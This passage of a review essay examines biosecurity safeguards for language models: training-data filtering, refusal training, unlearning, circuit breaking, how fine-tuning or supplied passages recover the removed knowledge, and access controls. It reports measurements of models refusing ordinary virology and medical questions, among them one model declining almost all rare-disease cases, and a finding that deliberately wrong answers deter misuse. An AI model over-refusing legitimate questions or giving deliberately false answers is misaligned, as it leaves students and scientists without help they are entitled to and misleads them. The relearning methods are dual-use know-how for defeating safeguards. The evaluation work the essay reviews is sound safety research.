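They compared the method with plain refusal training and several alternatives. RMU unlearns by scrambling a model's internal activity on the forget set, and NPO by training the model away from the unwanted answers. DPO here trains the model to prefer a refusal to an answer. The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions, averaged over three runs. The MMLU figure covers biology, virology and the non-science subjects, and the last column is the harmonic mean of safety and utility.

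| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Safety–utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.831 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.421 |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.688 |
| DPO | 37.5% | 44.9% | 0.537 |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 0.508 |

Token Inoculation reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to below chance, mostly because the model refused to answer, and preserved far more of the MMLU score than plain refusal training did. The model refused 33 of the 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 after plain refusal training.

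That improvement came from what fine-tuning taught the models to do with their knowledge of the hazard. Both versions started from a chat model that scored 79.2% on WMDP-Bio, so the version that refused 97 harmless questions also had plenty of hazardous knowledge, and that knowledge alone wasn't enough to make it refuse well.

Better refusal data might have achieved some of the same improvement, since the ordinary examples in both versions included no university-level virology. When Lee and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, they added almost 3,000 harmless questions from that field because the model would otherwise tend to refuse too much. They did not report trying plain refusal training in biology with harmless virology questions added.

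The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Plain refusal training averaged 0.421 across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.353, but scored 0.642 in a separate comparison of the method's components. On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, Token Inoculation scored 0.794 and plain refusal training 0.761, a difference well within the variation between runs. The team chose each method's settings using the same score they report, which tends to inflate the results for every method in the table.

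### The score with written answers

With the answer options removed, Lee and colleagues report a score of 0.868 for Token Inoculation. The published rates give the same figure. The original model answered 42.7% of hazardous questions and 34.3% of virology questions correctly, and the trained model answered 5.3% and 29.5%:

safety = 1 − 5.3/42.7 = 0.876

utility = 29.5/34.3 = 0.860

score = 2 × 0.876 × 0.860 / (0.876 + 0.860) = 0.868

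The model refused 50 of the 166 harmless virology questions (30.1%), but its utility was still 0.86 because its correct answers fell only from 57 to 49. The original model probably got many of the refused questions wrong, so refusing them did not lower the score. Students using the model as a tutor would still notice that it refused almost a third of their virology questions.

Refusal selectivity, with virology as the benign set, is 0.66 (1 − 30.1/87.9) for Token Inoculation and 0.49 (1 − 48.2/94.7) for plain refusal training. This is a real improvement if it holds up, but each method was run only once. However, judges found practical hazardous detail in 6.9% of the Token Inoculation model's replies to hazardous questions, about twice the 3.5% for plain refusal training.

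The model also refused questions outside virology. In another test, which used multiple-choice questions in a chat format, it refused 25.3% of virology questions and 20.4% of general biology questions. Its accuracy on general biology fell from 89.6% to 66.4%. A university group would probably find this unacceptable in a tutor, even though plain refusal training did much worse in the same project.

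The RMU and NPO results reveal little about whether a model that lacks hazardous knowledge can learn to refuse. Neither method includes refusal training, so it is unsurprising that models trained with them answered hazardous questions wrongly instead of refusing. Lee and colleagues did not give refusal training to a model trained on a filtered corpus, which is the comparison they need to support their argument.

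### What the 24 runs show

Lee and colleagues tested the link between knowledge and selectivity more directly by varying how many of the 2,000 marked questions had correct answers. They used five levels between 30% and 100%, with five runs at each, and kept the refusal examples the same. They measured how accurately each model answered hazardous questions when the marker was present and how selectively it refused when the marker was absent.

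Models with higher accuracy tended to refuse more selectively. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the runs rank on the two measures, was 0.54 (p < 0.01). The team left out one of the 25 runs because it excluded models that refused too few hazardous questions or too many virology questions. Excluding runs based on their refusals could bias a correlation that involves refusals, but one run is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

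A correlation of 0.54, squared, means that accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation in the runs' ranking. With 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the relationship is probably positive but could be weak.

The causal claim is harder to support. The team randomly assigned the share of correct training answers, but the 0.54 correlation is between selectivity and accuracy measured after training. Some runs may have trained more successfully, which could improve both measures. A second experiment, with longer answers, avoids this problem by correlating selectivity with the assigned share itself. That correlation was 0.52 over 15 runs, which supports the causal claim, but its p-value of 0.045 is only just below the usual threshold for significance.

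Accuracy with the marker is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. A model trained on many wrong answers may still know the right ones but have learned to give wrong ones when the marker is present. Every run began with the same model, which had already been trained on the hazardous corpus. The experiment therefore shows that consistent, correct training answers may help a model refuse selectively, but it can't show what happens to a model that was never trained on the material.

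The method also depends on closed weights. With the marker present, the Qwen model scored 80.4% on WMDP-Bio, slightly above the original, so all the tested knowledge remained. The refusals protect the public only while the developer controls the model and the software that serves it. Even if Lee and colleagues are right about refusal, a developer planning an open-weight release can't rely on this method alone.

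### "I can't answer" and "I won't answer"

If a model with no knowledge of a hazard can refuse a question because it is unfamiliar, that refusal may resemble an "I don't know" answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of response inside three chat models and a further-trained version of each.

They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which calls for a refusal based on knowledge. Another might ask for a real person's private number, which calls for a refusal based on safety. The other two are similar requests that the model should answer. The team then used the same kind of subtraction that Chhabra and colleagues used for SPECTRA to find one refusal direction for "cannot answer" and another for "will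 not answer".

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a shared axis. This result follows from the first, because the share along an axis halfway between two directions with cosine similarity c is always √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.92 when c = 0.70.

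A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give about 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the final layers. Son and colleagues conclude that, in a model, the decision to refuse forms before the specific reason for it.

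The shared part makes Rathi and Radford's result more plausible, because a model could use much of the same internal machinery to decline an unfamiliar question and a dangerous one. But the lopsided transfer suggests that a model that reliably admits ignorance may still fail to refuse a hazardous question it can partly answer. Filters always leave some material behind, so even a filtered model needs refusal training that explicitly covers safety.

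The prompts were simple, and the team kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, which leaves out ambiguous cases. Most importantly, the "cannot answer" prompts were about things that don't exist or that nobody could verify. But when a filtered model is asked about a real virus, the answer exists and was just missing from its training text. Nobody has shown that these two kinds of ignorance look alike inside a model.

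Teaching the models to admit ignorance before teaching them to refuse unsafe requests preserved their general abilities, while the reverse order substantially reduced them. A group that wants its tutor to do both would have reason to try teaching it to admit ignorance first.

### Real conflicts and different measurements

The general claim that filtering harms refusal conflicts most clearly with the model that refused better after its developers removed medical words. If a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it, that model should have failed. The claim can be true only in a narrower form, that a model needs knowledge of a subject to make fine distinctions within it.

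Rathi and Radford's document-filtered and token-filtered models also gave conflicting results, even though both received the same refusal training and the same test. The filtering method can therefore determine whether refusals improve or get worse. The less encouraging result applies to developers who use document filters, as most published biology work does, although the experiment with a refusal symbol suggests that better refusal training might fix the problem.

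The toxicity studies test whether a model can identify or avoid a style of writing, not whether it can decline questions about a subject missing from its training data. They are good evidence against assuming that removing unpleasant text always makes a model easier to control, but weak evidence about virology.

Token Inoculation tests a finer distinction than the medical experiment does, which may explain why their results seem to support opposite conclusions. Rathi and Radford asked models to separate health questions from general instructions, while Lee and colleagues asked them to separate hazardous biology from ordinary virology. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the virology questions fell within the region of the model's internal activity that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. The token-filtered models' trouble telling neurology from infectious disease fits the view that such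 close distinctions require some knowledge. Rathi and Radford also say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

Poorer refusals would not necessarily make a filtered model more dangerous. The share of hazardous questions that a model answers correctly is:

(1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse

Suppose an unfiltered model refuses 90% of hazardous questions and correctly answers 60% of the rest, or 6% overall. A filtered model might refuse only 60% but correctly answer just 10% of the rest, or 4% overall. The larger worry may be that students and scientists would get refusals or confident mistakes when they ask about harmless virology.

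A direct test would start with two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered for hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues' models nearly meet this condition. Researchers would give both models the same refusal training, including harmless virology questions with answers, and adjust it until both refused the same share of hazardous questions. They would then compare how often each model refused ordinary virology questions. If the filtered model refused more of them, that would support the narrower claim that a model must know a hazard to distinguish hazardous questions from similar harmless ones. If the two refused equally often, good refusal examples would probably be enough to teach that distinction.

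## Whether filtered knowledge stays out

A developer can measure what a filtered model doesn't know at release, but the missing knowledge could return later. If the model's weights are public, other people may fine-tune it on ordinary text or on the subject that the filter removed. Users of any chat model can also paste documents containing the missing knowledge into their questions.

A rise in the filtered model's score is easier to judge as a share of the gap that filtering created:

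recovered share = (filtered model after − filtered model before) / (unfiltered model − filtered model before)

The share is 0 if nothing has returned and 1 if the filtered model scores as high as the unfiltered one. It needs no correction for guessing, because chance cancels out of both differences. On WMDP-Bio with the options hidden, O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored 24.4% and their unfiltered model scored 36.3%. If later training raised the filtered model's score to 30.4%, the model would have regained about half of the gap (6.0/11.9).

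### Later training on ordinary text

Many organisations fine-tune open models on their own documents, most of which have nothing to do with biology. Such documents can't teach a model hazardous facts that they don't contain, so if the facts come back after fine-tuning, the model probably had them all along and the safeguard was only hiding them.

To test for this, a developer can run general text through the same filter, fine-tune the filtered model on what remains, and repeat the biology tests. A clear rise in the score across several runs would count as failure, but a rise of one or two points would not, because a score near 25% on the 1,076 hidden-option questions has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

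The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed this test with Wikipedia articles as the general text. O'Brien and colleagues gave the same training to models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking adds small modules to a model and trains them to preserve its internal activity on harmless text and to change that activity on hazardous text until it no longer resembles the original. This scrambles the information the model would use to answer, but does not undo the training that produced it.

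Before further training, the two safeguards performed about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the answer options were hidden. After fine-tuning on general text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A developer who tested the models only before fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect this.

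The university group's textbooks are a harder case because they are related to biology but aren't part of the material a filter targets. A result from general text doesn't show whether a chapter on viral replication would bring back some of what a filter removed. If the group starts from a filtered model, the comparison with plant textbooks suggested earlier would show whether it does.

### Later training on the missing subject

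A filtered model can still learn biology, so enough training on the missing subject will eventually teach it what the filter removed. The developer therefore needs to test how much training this takes. Before testing, it should decide what share of the removed knowledge would be unacceptable for the model to relearn, and how much computing, data and skill it expects a determined person to have. The safeguard fails if the model can relearn that share with those resources.

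The test should also include facts the new training text leaves out. If the model regains those too, it is probably recalling them, and the filter was weaker than the first scores suggested. Slow progress limited to the facts in the text looks more like the model is learning them for the first time.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. They withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. This is the strongest evidence so far that filtering does more than hide knowledge.

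The barrier is lower than it sounds. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model originally. O'Brien and colleagues themselves write that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can run several thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing the filter at under $100 of computing time.

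That estimate assumes suitable text is ready to use and the person knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the skill. They point to the $200,000 cost of building the WMDP tests and their data, and suggest a comparable collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Truly hazardous material could be even harder to assemble. The argument is reasonable, but this difficulty protects a model only until somebody shares such a collection. Nobody has measured how training on proxy text compares with training on truly hazardous text.

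The 10,000-step figure also applies only to the methods the team tried. Although this kind of test can show that a safeguard is weak, it can't rule out a method that needs fewer steps.

### A passage placed in front of the model

A model can still read and use facts in its prompt that were filtered out of its training data. If a user supplies a paper with a question, the model may give an answer that it could not have given from memory. Chat services that search the web add such text to the prompt automatically.

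O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied with a question. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy for anyone with it. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

A developer can run the same comparison by giving the filtered and unfiltered models each question with and without the passage. If the two models do about equally well with the passage, filtering has failed as a safeguard for this use. The filtered model may still not be dangerous. As O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can find the document can also read it, so a model that repeats one sentence from an abstract adds little.

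The developer could measure the risk better with harder questions that require combining several papers or noticing what an author has left unsaid. It could then compare the answers of people who have the documents and the model with those of people who have only the documents. If the model gave people a large advantage, that would be a more serious failure than a good score on questions whose answers are printed in the passage.

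Circuit breaking helped here because it acts on whatever text the model is processing, including text the user has just supplied. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer the biology questions even with the abstract in the prompt. The combination also protected better than either safeguard alone when the prompt included worked examples, and when O'Brien and colleagues interfered directly with the models' internal activity. Filtering in turn helps when later training removes the circuit breaking, because the model has less of the hazardous knowledge to begin with. No combination they tested withstood further training on the subject together with passages supplied in the prompt.

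The combination should be more useful for closed-weight models, because their users can supply passages but normally can't retrain the model. How much it would hinder students is less clear. The 1,000 abstracts came from the biology forget set, which includes a good deal of harmless science, so some of the apparent success may be models failing to understand ordinary papers. A developer should therefore also supply harmless passages, such as a textbook page on the immune cells that control Epstein–Barr virus, and check that the model can still answer questions about them.

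### How relearning changes with model size

Rathi and Radford also measured relearning in their medical experiment, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained each protected model on medical papers until it could predict them as well as the original unfiltered model did. They also tested the unlearning method RMU on models that had learned medicine normally.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned one to catch up. The model trained with medical words masked needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with those words removed needed 13 times as many. Most filters for hazardous biology work on whole documents, so the smallest advantage, 1.5 times, is the most relevant to them.

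Larger models relearned medicine with a smaller share of their original training compute, whichever safeguard they had. The share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. This is consistent with the earlier finding that filtering is more effective in larger models, because that finding concerns how far behind a filtered model starts, and the relearning test measures how quickly it catches up.

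Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment and added another defence, which they call suppression. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's predictions.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filter | Document filter, then RMU | Medical words removed | Document filter and suppression |
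|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With the document filter alone, the largest model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Smaller models needed about as many tokens, but the largest had trained on about nine times as much text as the smallest, so the tokens it needed to relearn equaled a much smaller fraction of its training text, as Rathi and Radford found. Unlearning after filtering barely raised the number of tokens needed, while suppression raised it about 20-fold for the largest model.

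One filter held for 300 million tokens and another for 100,000, but much of that difference probably comes from what the teams measured. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, whereas the medical experiments measured how well a model predicts the words of a paper. The unfiltered models had learned mainly from educational web pages, so a filtered model could close part of the gap by picking up the style of medical papers. It might then predict the words as well as the unfiltered model while knowing far fewer medical facts. A developer should report both measures and treat a quick recovery in prediction as a warning, without assuming that the facts have returned as quickly.

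Suppression somewhat harmed nearby knowledge. At the largest size, it weakened the model's answers to biology questions a little more than filtering alone did, though the damage to medicine was far greater. Glarou and Jaggi also used a gentler setting at that size than for the smaller models, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. They did not test real hazards or models above about a billion parameters.

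Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are far larger than any model in these experiments, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results will carry over to them. A very capable model might learn from the few documents that a filter missed. Rathi and Radford warn that it might also pick up a dangerous skill from a handful of examples that a search tool finds. It might even work out a missing fact from the ordinary biology it still knows. *Deep Ignorance* couldn't test these possibilities well, because even its unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions and none of its models had received chat training.

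Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even then. A model that has to reason its way to a missing fact will write out much of that reasoning, which gives a monitoring program more chances to notice it. This could help the developer of a closed-weight model, but it offers little protection once someone else runs a copy of the weights, because they can leave out the monitor.

### Models trained on biological sequences

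Some models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. A protein language model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns by predicting hidden letters. Genome models learn from DNA in a similar way. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and several have left viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard.

Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard by training models from scratch with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of proteins and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins along with closely related proteins from other organisms. They then tested how well the models predicted hidden amino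 acids, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. On this evidence, the filters caused almost no loss outside viral proteins.

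The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, a single family accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss in predicting hidden amino acids, and for several other families the change in mutation predictions was close to zero. Broader filtering had diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing about 42 times as many proteins increased the effect only 1.6-fold.

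Further training on the removed proteins undid the safeguard, restoring almost all of the lost performance at every model size. Even for the 3-billion-parameter model, the computing time cost less than $80. The models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain. By the test suggested for text, the safeguard clearly fails against anyone with a modest budget and access to the sequences.

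Restoring the filtered knowledge took more training in larger models. It also took a larger share of their original training tokens, which is the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn faster per step but start further behind. The two studies' designs may also contribute to the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more, so the same amount of relearning is a smaller share of the original training.

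The rise may not continue either. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the compute needed for recovery grew three- to six-fold. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, which could explain most or all of that growth. The amount of data needed may therefore have levelled off, but this is uncertain because each model was trained only once and there are few measurements at the largest size.

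There is similar evidence from Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the organisms that include animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) evaluated it with BioRiskEval, a set of tests they introduced in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that further training could quickly restore some of the missing ability. Even before that training, signals in the model's internal activity helped predict certain viral traits, which suggests the filter had not kept out all the relevant knowledge.

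The practical danger from Evo 2 appears limited. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language summary of the work, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe the model's predictions as too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. Its predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with laboratory measurements. There is no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare it with, so the tests can't show how much ability the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained matched models that make this comparison possible for proteins.

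Filtering probably works differently for sequences than for text because related organisms share much of their sequence. A paper about one herpesvirus may not mention a given fact about another, but the genomes of two closely related viruses are largely alike. Wei, Che and colleagues found that learning carried over easily between close relatives and much less between distant ones. The protein results fit this pattern, since removing some viral families had little effect on the model's performance on others.

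Viral proteins also fold and bind by the same chemistry as other proteins, so a model can learn something about them from sequences that no virus filter would remove. This may explain some of the signals that remained in Evo 2. In the protein models, further training on non-viral measurements even recovered part of the lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins. Training a sequence model on permitted data can therefore restore some of what a filter removed, whereas the text models in *Deep Ignorance* showed no such effect from general prose.

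The missing data is also easier to obtain for sequence models than for language models. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public and in a standard format, while experts would need time and money to assemble a good collection of hazardous text. This removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues emphasize most. Developers of sequence models should therefore test close and distant relatives of the removed viruses separately, and compare the results with those of an unfiltered model of the same size.

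## Deciding what to leave out and who gets the full model

A developer with an accurate filter still has to decide what to remove, and whether some users should have access to biology knowledge that others don't. For each kind of text, the developer can ask who would benefit from it, who could misuse it, what else that person would need to do so, and how easily anyone could find it elsewhere.

The question of which immune cells control Epstein–Barr virus is an easy case. Medical students need the answer, ordinary textbooks contain it, and it has no obvious misuse. New laboratory measurements of how changes to a dangerous virus affect its spread are at the other extreme. Vaccine researchers could use them, but few laboratories can produce them, so someone planning harm might have no other source. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a harder example, the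 question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine designers need the answer and textbooks give it in general terms, but Wybitul argues that someone could combine it with other harmless-looking answers to do harm.

As a rough rule, keeping a kind of text in the corpus makes sense when:

U × b > M × (p₁ − p₀) × H

U is the number of legitimate users, and b is what each gains from the model beyond what they could look up. M is the number of people who would attempt harm, and H is the harm if one succeeds. Their chance of success is p₁ if the model learned the text and p₀ if it didn't. Nobody can estimate M or H with much confidence, so people who accept the same evidence about p₁ and p₀ can still disagree about what to remove.

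If a paper is easy to find with a search, leaving it out of the training data makes little difference to scientists or to people planning harm. It makes more difference to both if the model can explain and combine papers better than they could alone.

### What novices gained from a model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much language models help people with almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, 153 participants had eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver genes. About half could use the internet but not AI tools. The rest could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety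 classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the much lower rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

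Other results lean towards a modest benefit. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of those without), but the difference just missed statistical significance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the team added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text can't.

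The trial compared novices who had a model with novices who had none, so it also suggests an upper limit on what filtering could have achieved for this group. Removing some biology from a model can hardly protect more than removing the model entirely.

That limit applies only to models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. The participants also received a working laboratory and its materials, which a novice outside the study would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

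In contrast to the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices did much better on computer-based tasks when they used language models, often reaching expert level or above, and that the models' safeguards did little to stop them. Both results make sense if models can already supply much of the knowledge but novices still lack the hands-on skill for laboratory work. The laboratory trial is therefore less reassuring about trained scientists, who already have that skill.

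### The case for removal

Removing biology data is most attractive to a developer that plans to publish its model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies or correct their refusals later. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also resisted further training for much longer than models with safeguards added afterwards.

At least one commercial developer has recently used this approach for cybersecurity. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and plans to publish the weights by November 4, 2026. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, but it still outperformed its predecessor. If these unverified results are right,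 filtering only partly offset the new model's gain in hacking ability.

Removal also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers, and the developer can't restore it without more training. A person planning harm can still paste the missing papers into a prompt. The case for removal is convincing for a small set of the most hazardous papers, because their few legitimate readers can supply the papers themselves and a novice may not know which ones to look for. The case becomes weaker as the filter extends into ordinary virology, where it is likely to make most of its mistakes.

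### Refusals and the Fable 5 study

A developer that keeps its weights private can leave biology in the training data and have the model refuse hazardous requests. Scientists then have a model that understands their field, and the developer can correct a mistaken refusal without pretraining again. But the model can also end up refusing harmless questions, as a recent commercial model seems to have done.

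Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested an Anthropic model released in June 2026 and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. These are the results for the four text-only tests.

| Test | Questions | Refused | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% |
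| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.4% | Only 6 scored |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of these tests. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because all three models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

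The questions Fable 5 refused are a concern for anyone building a biology tutor. Questions from the preclinical science exam made up 92.3% of the MedQA questions it refused, but only 45.1% of those it answered. In RareBench, it refused cases of phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder that many countries screen newborns for.

When the team reworded the RareBench prompt to remove the clinical role, the model still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 questions it had refused before. Refusal rates ranged from 48.8% to 99.7% across the collections that supplied the cases, and the team concludes that disease type best predicts refusal. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they appear to come from the reworded one, because the underlying counts add up to 1,011 of 1,115.

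Okonkwo and colleagues do not know what caused the refusals. They report that Anthropic describes a biology and chemistry classifier aimed at dual-use content that could help malicious actors. Either that classifier is triggered by material far outside its stated target, or something Anthropic hasn't described caused the refusals. Most refused MedXpertQA questions got an empty reply that the company's interface marked as a refusal, which suggests that something outside the model blocked them. The team also notes that Anthropic reports an average trigger rate below 5% of sessions, but that average covers all kinds of use, so a higher rate on medical questions is consistent with it.

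The team asked each question only once, so the exact rates are uncertain. If an outside classifier is responsible, the study is not evidence about the effect of training data. That would also support the best defense of the refusals, which is that they are easy to fix. Fable 5 evidently still has the knowledge, and Anthropic could adjust a classifier without changing the model. Until it does, students who ask those questions get no answer.

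*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* raises another problem with refusals, which is that they reveal a safeguard, so a determined user may look elsewhere. The paper found that plausible but wrong answers were often more effective than refusals. Giving wrong answers would be a terrible policy for a tutor, though, because a student who asked a harmless question would have no way to tell that the answer was false.

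### Identity checks and a separate database

The same question can be harmless from one person and worrying from another, and a model that sees only the text can't verify who is asking. Wybitul proposes that providers sort sensitive biology into categories and decide what proof a user needs to access each one. While the model writes a reply, the system would identify the content's category and check whether the user has access. If not, it could refuse and explain which check would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, it could let the model answer but log the exchange for review.

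In his example, anyone could get basic knowledge, but CRISPR gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, which he prices at under $2 per user. Questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Under that scheme, most undergraduates couldn't ask his question about antibodies, even though their textbooks discuss the topic.

Identity checks are easiest to justify when a provider applies them only to requests it would otherwise refuse, because a scientist who declines the check is no worse off than before. They are harder to justify for questions that the model currently answers. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but a virology student might face the check in almost every session.

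Checks also link people's names to sensitive questions, and a researcher in a country without the right certificates could lose access. Wybitul suggests privacy-preserving logs and manual approval for such researchers. Classifiers will still misclassify some questions, and a verified person can misuse an answer or share an account, though the provider can trace that account and close it.

Evidence that checks can be selective is still limited. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested a layered access system and could not confirm that it restricted the right requests. The upper confidence limits for the burden on matched harmless requests were 51.8% and 40.9%. The paper also counts refusals by the model's provider separately, because a layer added later can't reverse them. For example, a university that verifies its own students can't override a commercial model's refusal. Providers could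 test their checks with the prompts that Marshall and colleagues wrote for verified scientists.

The separate database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest is a form of trusted access built on a filtered model. When a trusted scientist asks a question, the model could retrieve relevant dual-use papers from the database and use them in its answer. Other users would get only what the model learned from its filtered corpus. If the filter removed a paper by mistake, the provider could also add it to the database without retraining the model.

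The team proposed this arrangement but did not test it. Its filtered models could answer questions from a single abstract, but advising a virologist who has twenty conflicting papers is much harder. An untrusted user could also paste in papers from elsewhere. Circuit breaking would make it harder for the model to use those papers, but it would also stop the model from using the database, unless the provider could switch it off for trusted users. Someone would need to check that the model works properly with circuit breaking off.

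### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about what commercial developers remove from their training data. The statements that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, including those from Anthropic and Meta, gave no precise details. Moonshot has since reported scores with and without its restrictions, though on its own test. Once it publishes the weights, other researchers can test the filtered model, but they will still need the unfiltered version to measure the filter's effect.

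Public information about who gets which safeguards is also incomplete. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues ran without safety classifiers, so companies have presumably made exceptions for approved research. Anthropic's documentation says that questions blocked on Fable 5 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Okonkwo and colleagues logged 1,945 refused items, and the interface named Fable 5 as the responding model every time. A customer who relied on the documentation would have expected answers to those questions.

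A company has a reason to withhold details from the public if they could help people get around a safeguard, but it can still show them to outside reviewers. *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a news roundup from Homeland Security News Wire, lists SecureBio's review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls it the first review of its kind.

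Developers also lack a shared standard for what to remove. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that no expert-backed framework clearly identifies which datasets are risky, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Some developers have voluntarily left out virology data, each using its own judgement.

### Rules for biological data

Pannu and others have proposed such a framework. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

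| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families likely to cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for the intended use |
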